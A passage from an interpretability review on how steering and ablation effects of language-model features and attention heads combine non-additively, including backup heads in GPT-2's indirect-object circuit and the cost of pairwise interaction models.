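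Ma and colleagues' two experiments differ in all these ways at once, so we can't tell from them which matters most. But there is separate evidence about range, because the residual fell in eight of nine settings when Ma and colleagues removed only half of each feature's contribution.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) tested how the size of a change affects the response, using individual neurons and similar components instead of SAE features. The researchers asked four models whether statements were true and picked out the one or two neurons that contributed most to each answer. They then gradually moved each neuron from its normal value towards its value on a matching statement with the opposite answer. Between those two values, the contributions of most of the later components they tested changed in nearly a straight line. Beyond that range, the responses levelled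 off.

*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that as steering strength increased, the intended trait usually became stronger at first and then weaker. *Why Steering Works* (2026) proposes that strong steering produces activations unlike those the model normally has, which later layers process less reliably. If doubling the steering strength of one feature can weaken its effect, adding a second feature with a similar direction can too.

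Prediction may also be harder for larger sets. In a smaller version of the steering test, with 384 combinations, the residual when predicting from individual effects was 0.26 with six features and 0.79 with 20. In a removal test on Gemma 3 1B, where the model had to work out who received an object, the residual rose only from 0.055 to 0.069 over the same range.

Steering vectors made from average activations instead of SAE features have shown similar limits when combined for different goals. Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, found that two vectors generally worked well together when they were nearly perpendicular and each was added at its own best layer. Combining a vector for language with one for conciseness became less reliable in later layers, where the two were more similar. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for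 Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026), traits became weaker as more vectors were added, and with four traits most methods had no effect or the opposite of the intended effect. Features for one concept often have similar directions, as the eleven San Francisco features did, so their joint effect may be among the harder to predict.

### Backups that single tests miss

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) give a clear example of parts that seem unimportant when tested one at a time. They studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Earlier researchers had found three main attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that help the model answer "Mary", and eight backup heads that can take over from them. The model's preference for the right name is normally 2.57, and the table shows how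 much removing these heads reduces it.

| Heads removed | Sum of separate effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| Three main heads | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backup heads | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing either group alone did little damage, but removing both did almost twice as much as the sum of their separate effects. For a random set of the same size, the separate effects roughly added up to the joint effect.

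Gong and colleagues prove that measurements on single components of an intact model cannot always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. They therefore remove the main heads first and then measure how much more each remaining head matters. This identified the backup heads with a detection score of 0.94, compared with 0.60 for removing heads one at a time. The method requires knowing the main heads in advance.

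Ahmad and colleagues dispute the idea that backups switch on when something fails. They argue that these components already oppose the main signal in the normal model, and that removing the signal releases this opposition. Gong and colleagues' results fit a gradual response of this kind. As they weakened the main heads in four equal steps, the average effect of removing a backup head rose almost evenly from 0.047 to 0.104. Whichever explanation is right, testing a backup head only in the intact model would miss most of its importance.

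Kendiukhov ablated sets of three features in Geneformer and found that the joint effect on later features exceeded the sum of the separate effects in only 7 of 5,000 cases. But that sum used the absolute value of each effect, so effects of +1 and −1 that add up exactly to zero would seem to have less effect together than their sum of 2.

### Enrichment tests based on single features

In the two-feature example, adding both features of either pair raises the score by 0.35. But the redundant features raise it by an average of 0.30 when added separately, and the complementary ones by only 0.05. An enrichment test based on single-feature steering would therefore rank the redundant pair far higher, even though the two pairs steer equally well when their features are added together.

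Single-feature ablation would reverse this ranking. When both features are active, removing one lowers the score by 0.05 for the redundant pair and by 0.30 for the complementary pair. Running both tests is therefore more informative than running either alone. If a set's members have large effects when added separately but small effects when removed separately, they are probably redundant, and the best single feature may do almost as well as the set.

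Measuring every interaction quickly becomes impractical. A pairwise model of K features has

1 + K + K(K − 1)/2

coefficients, which is 137 for 16 features and 20,101 for 200. Ma and colleagues' pairwise models improved the ranking in only 9 of the 18 settings when they used 160 subsets to fit them, and in all 18 when they used 224. At the same ratio of subsets to coefficients, 200 features would need about 33,000 subsets for each prompt.

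For a large set, measuring the joint effect directly takes less work than predicting it from the members. A researcher could steer with the whole set and then with random halves of it, keeping each feature's strength the same. If the halves work almost as well as the whole, the set contains more features than it needs or the combined steering is already too strong. Retesting the whole set at lower strengths would help distinguish these explanations.
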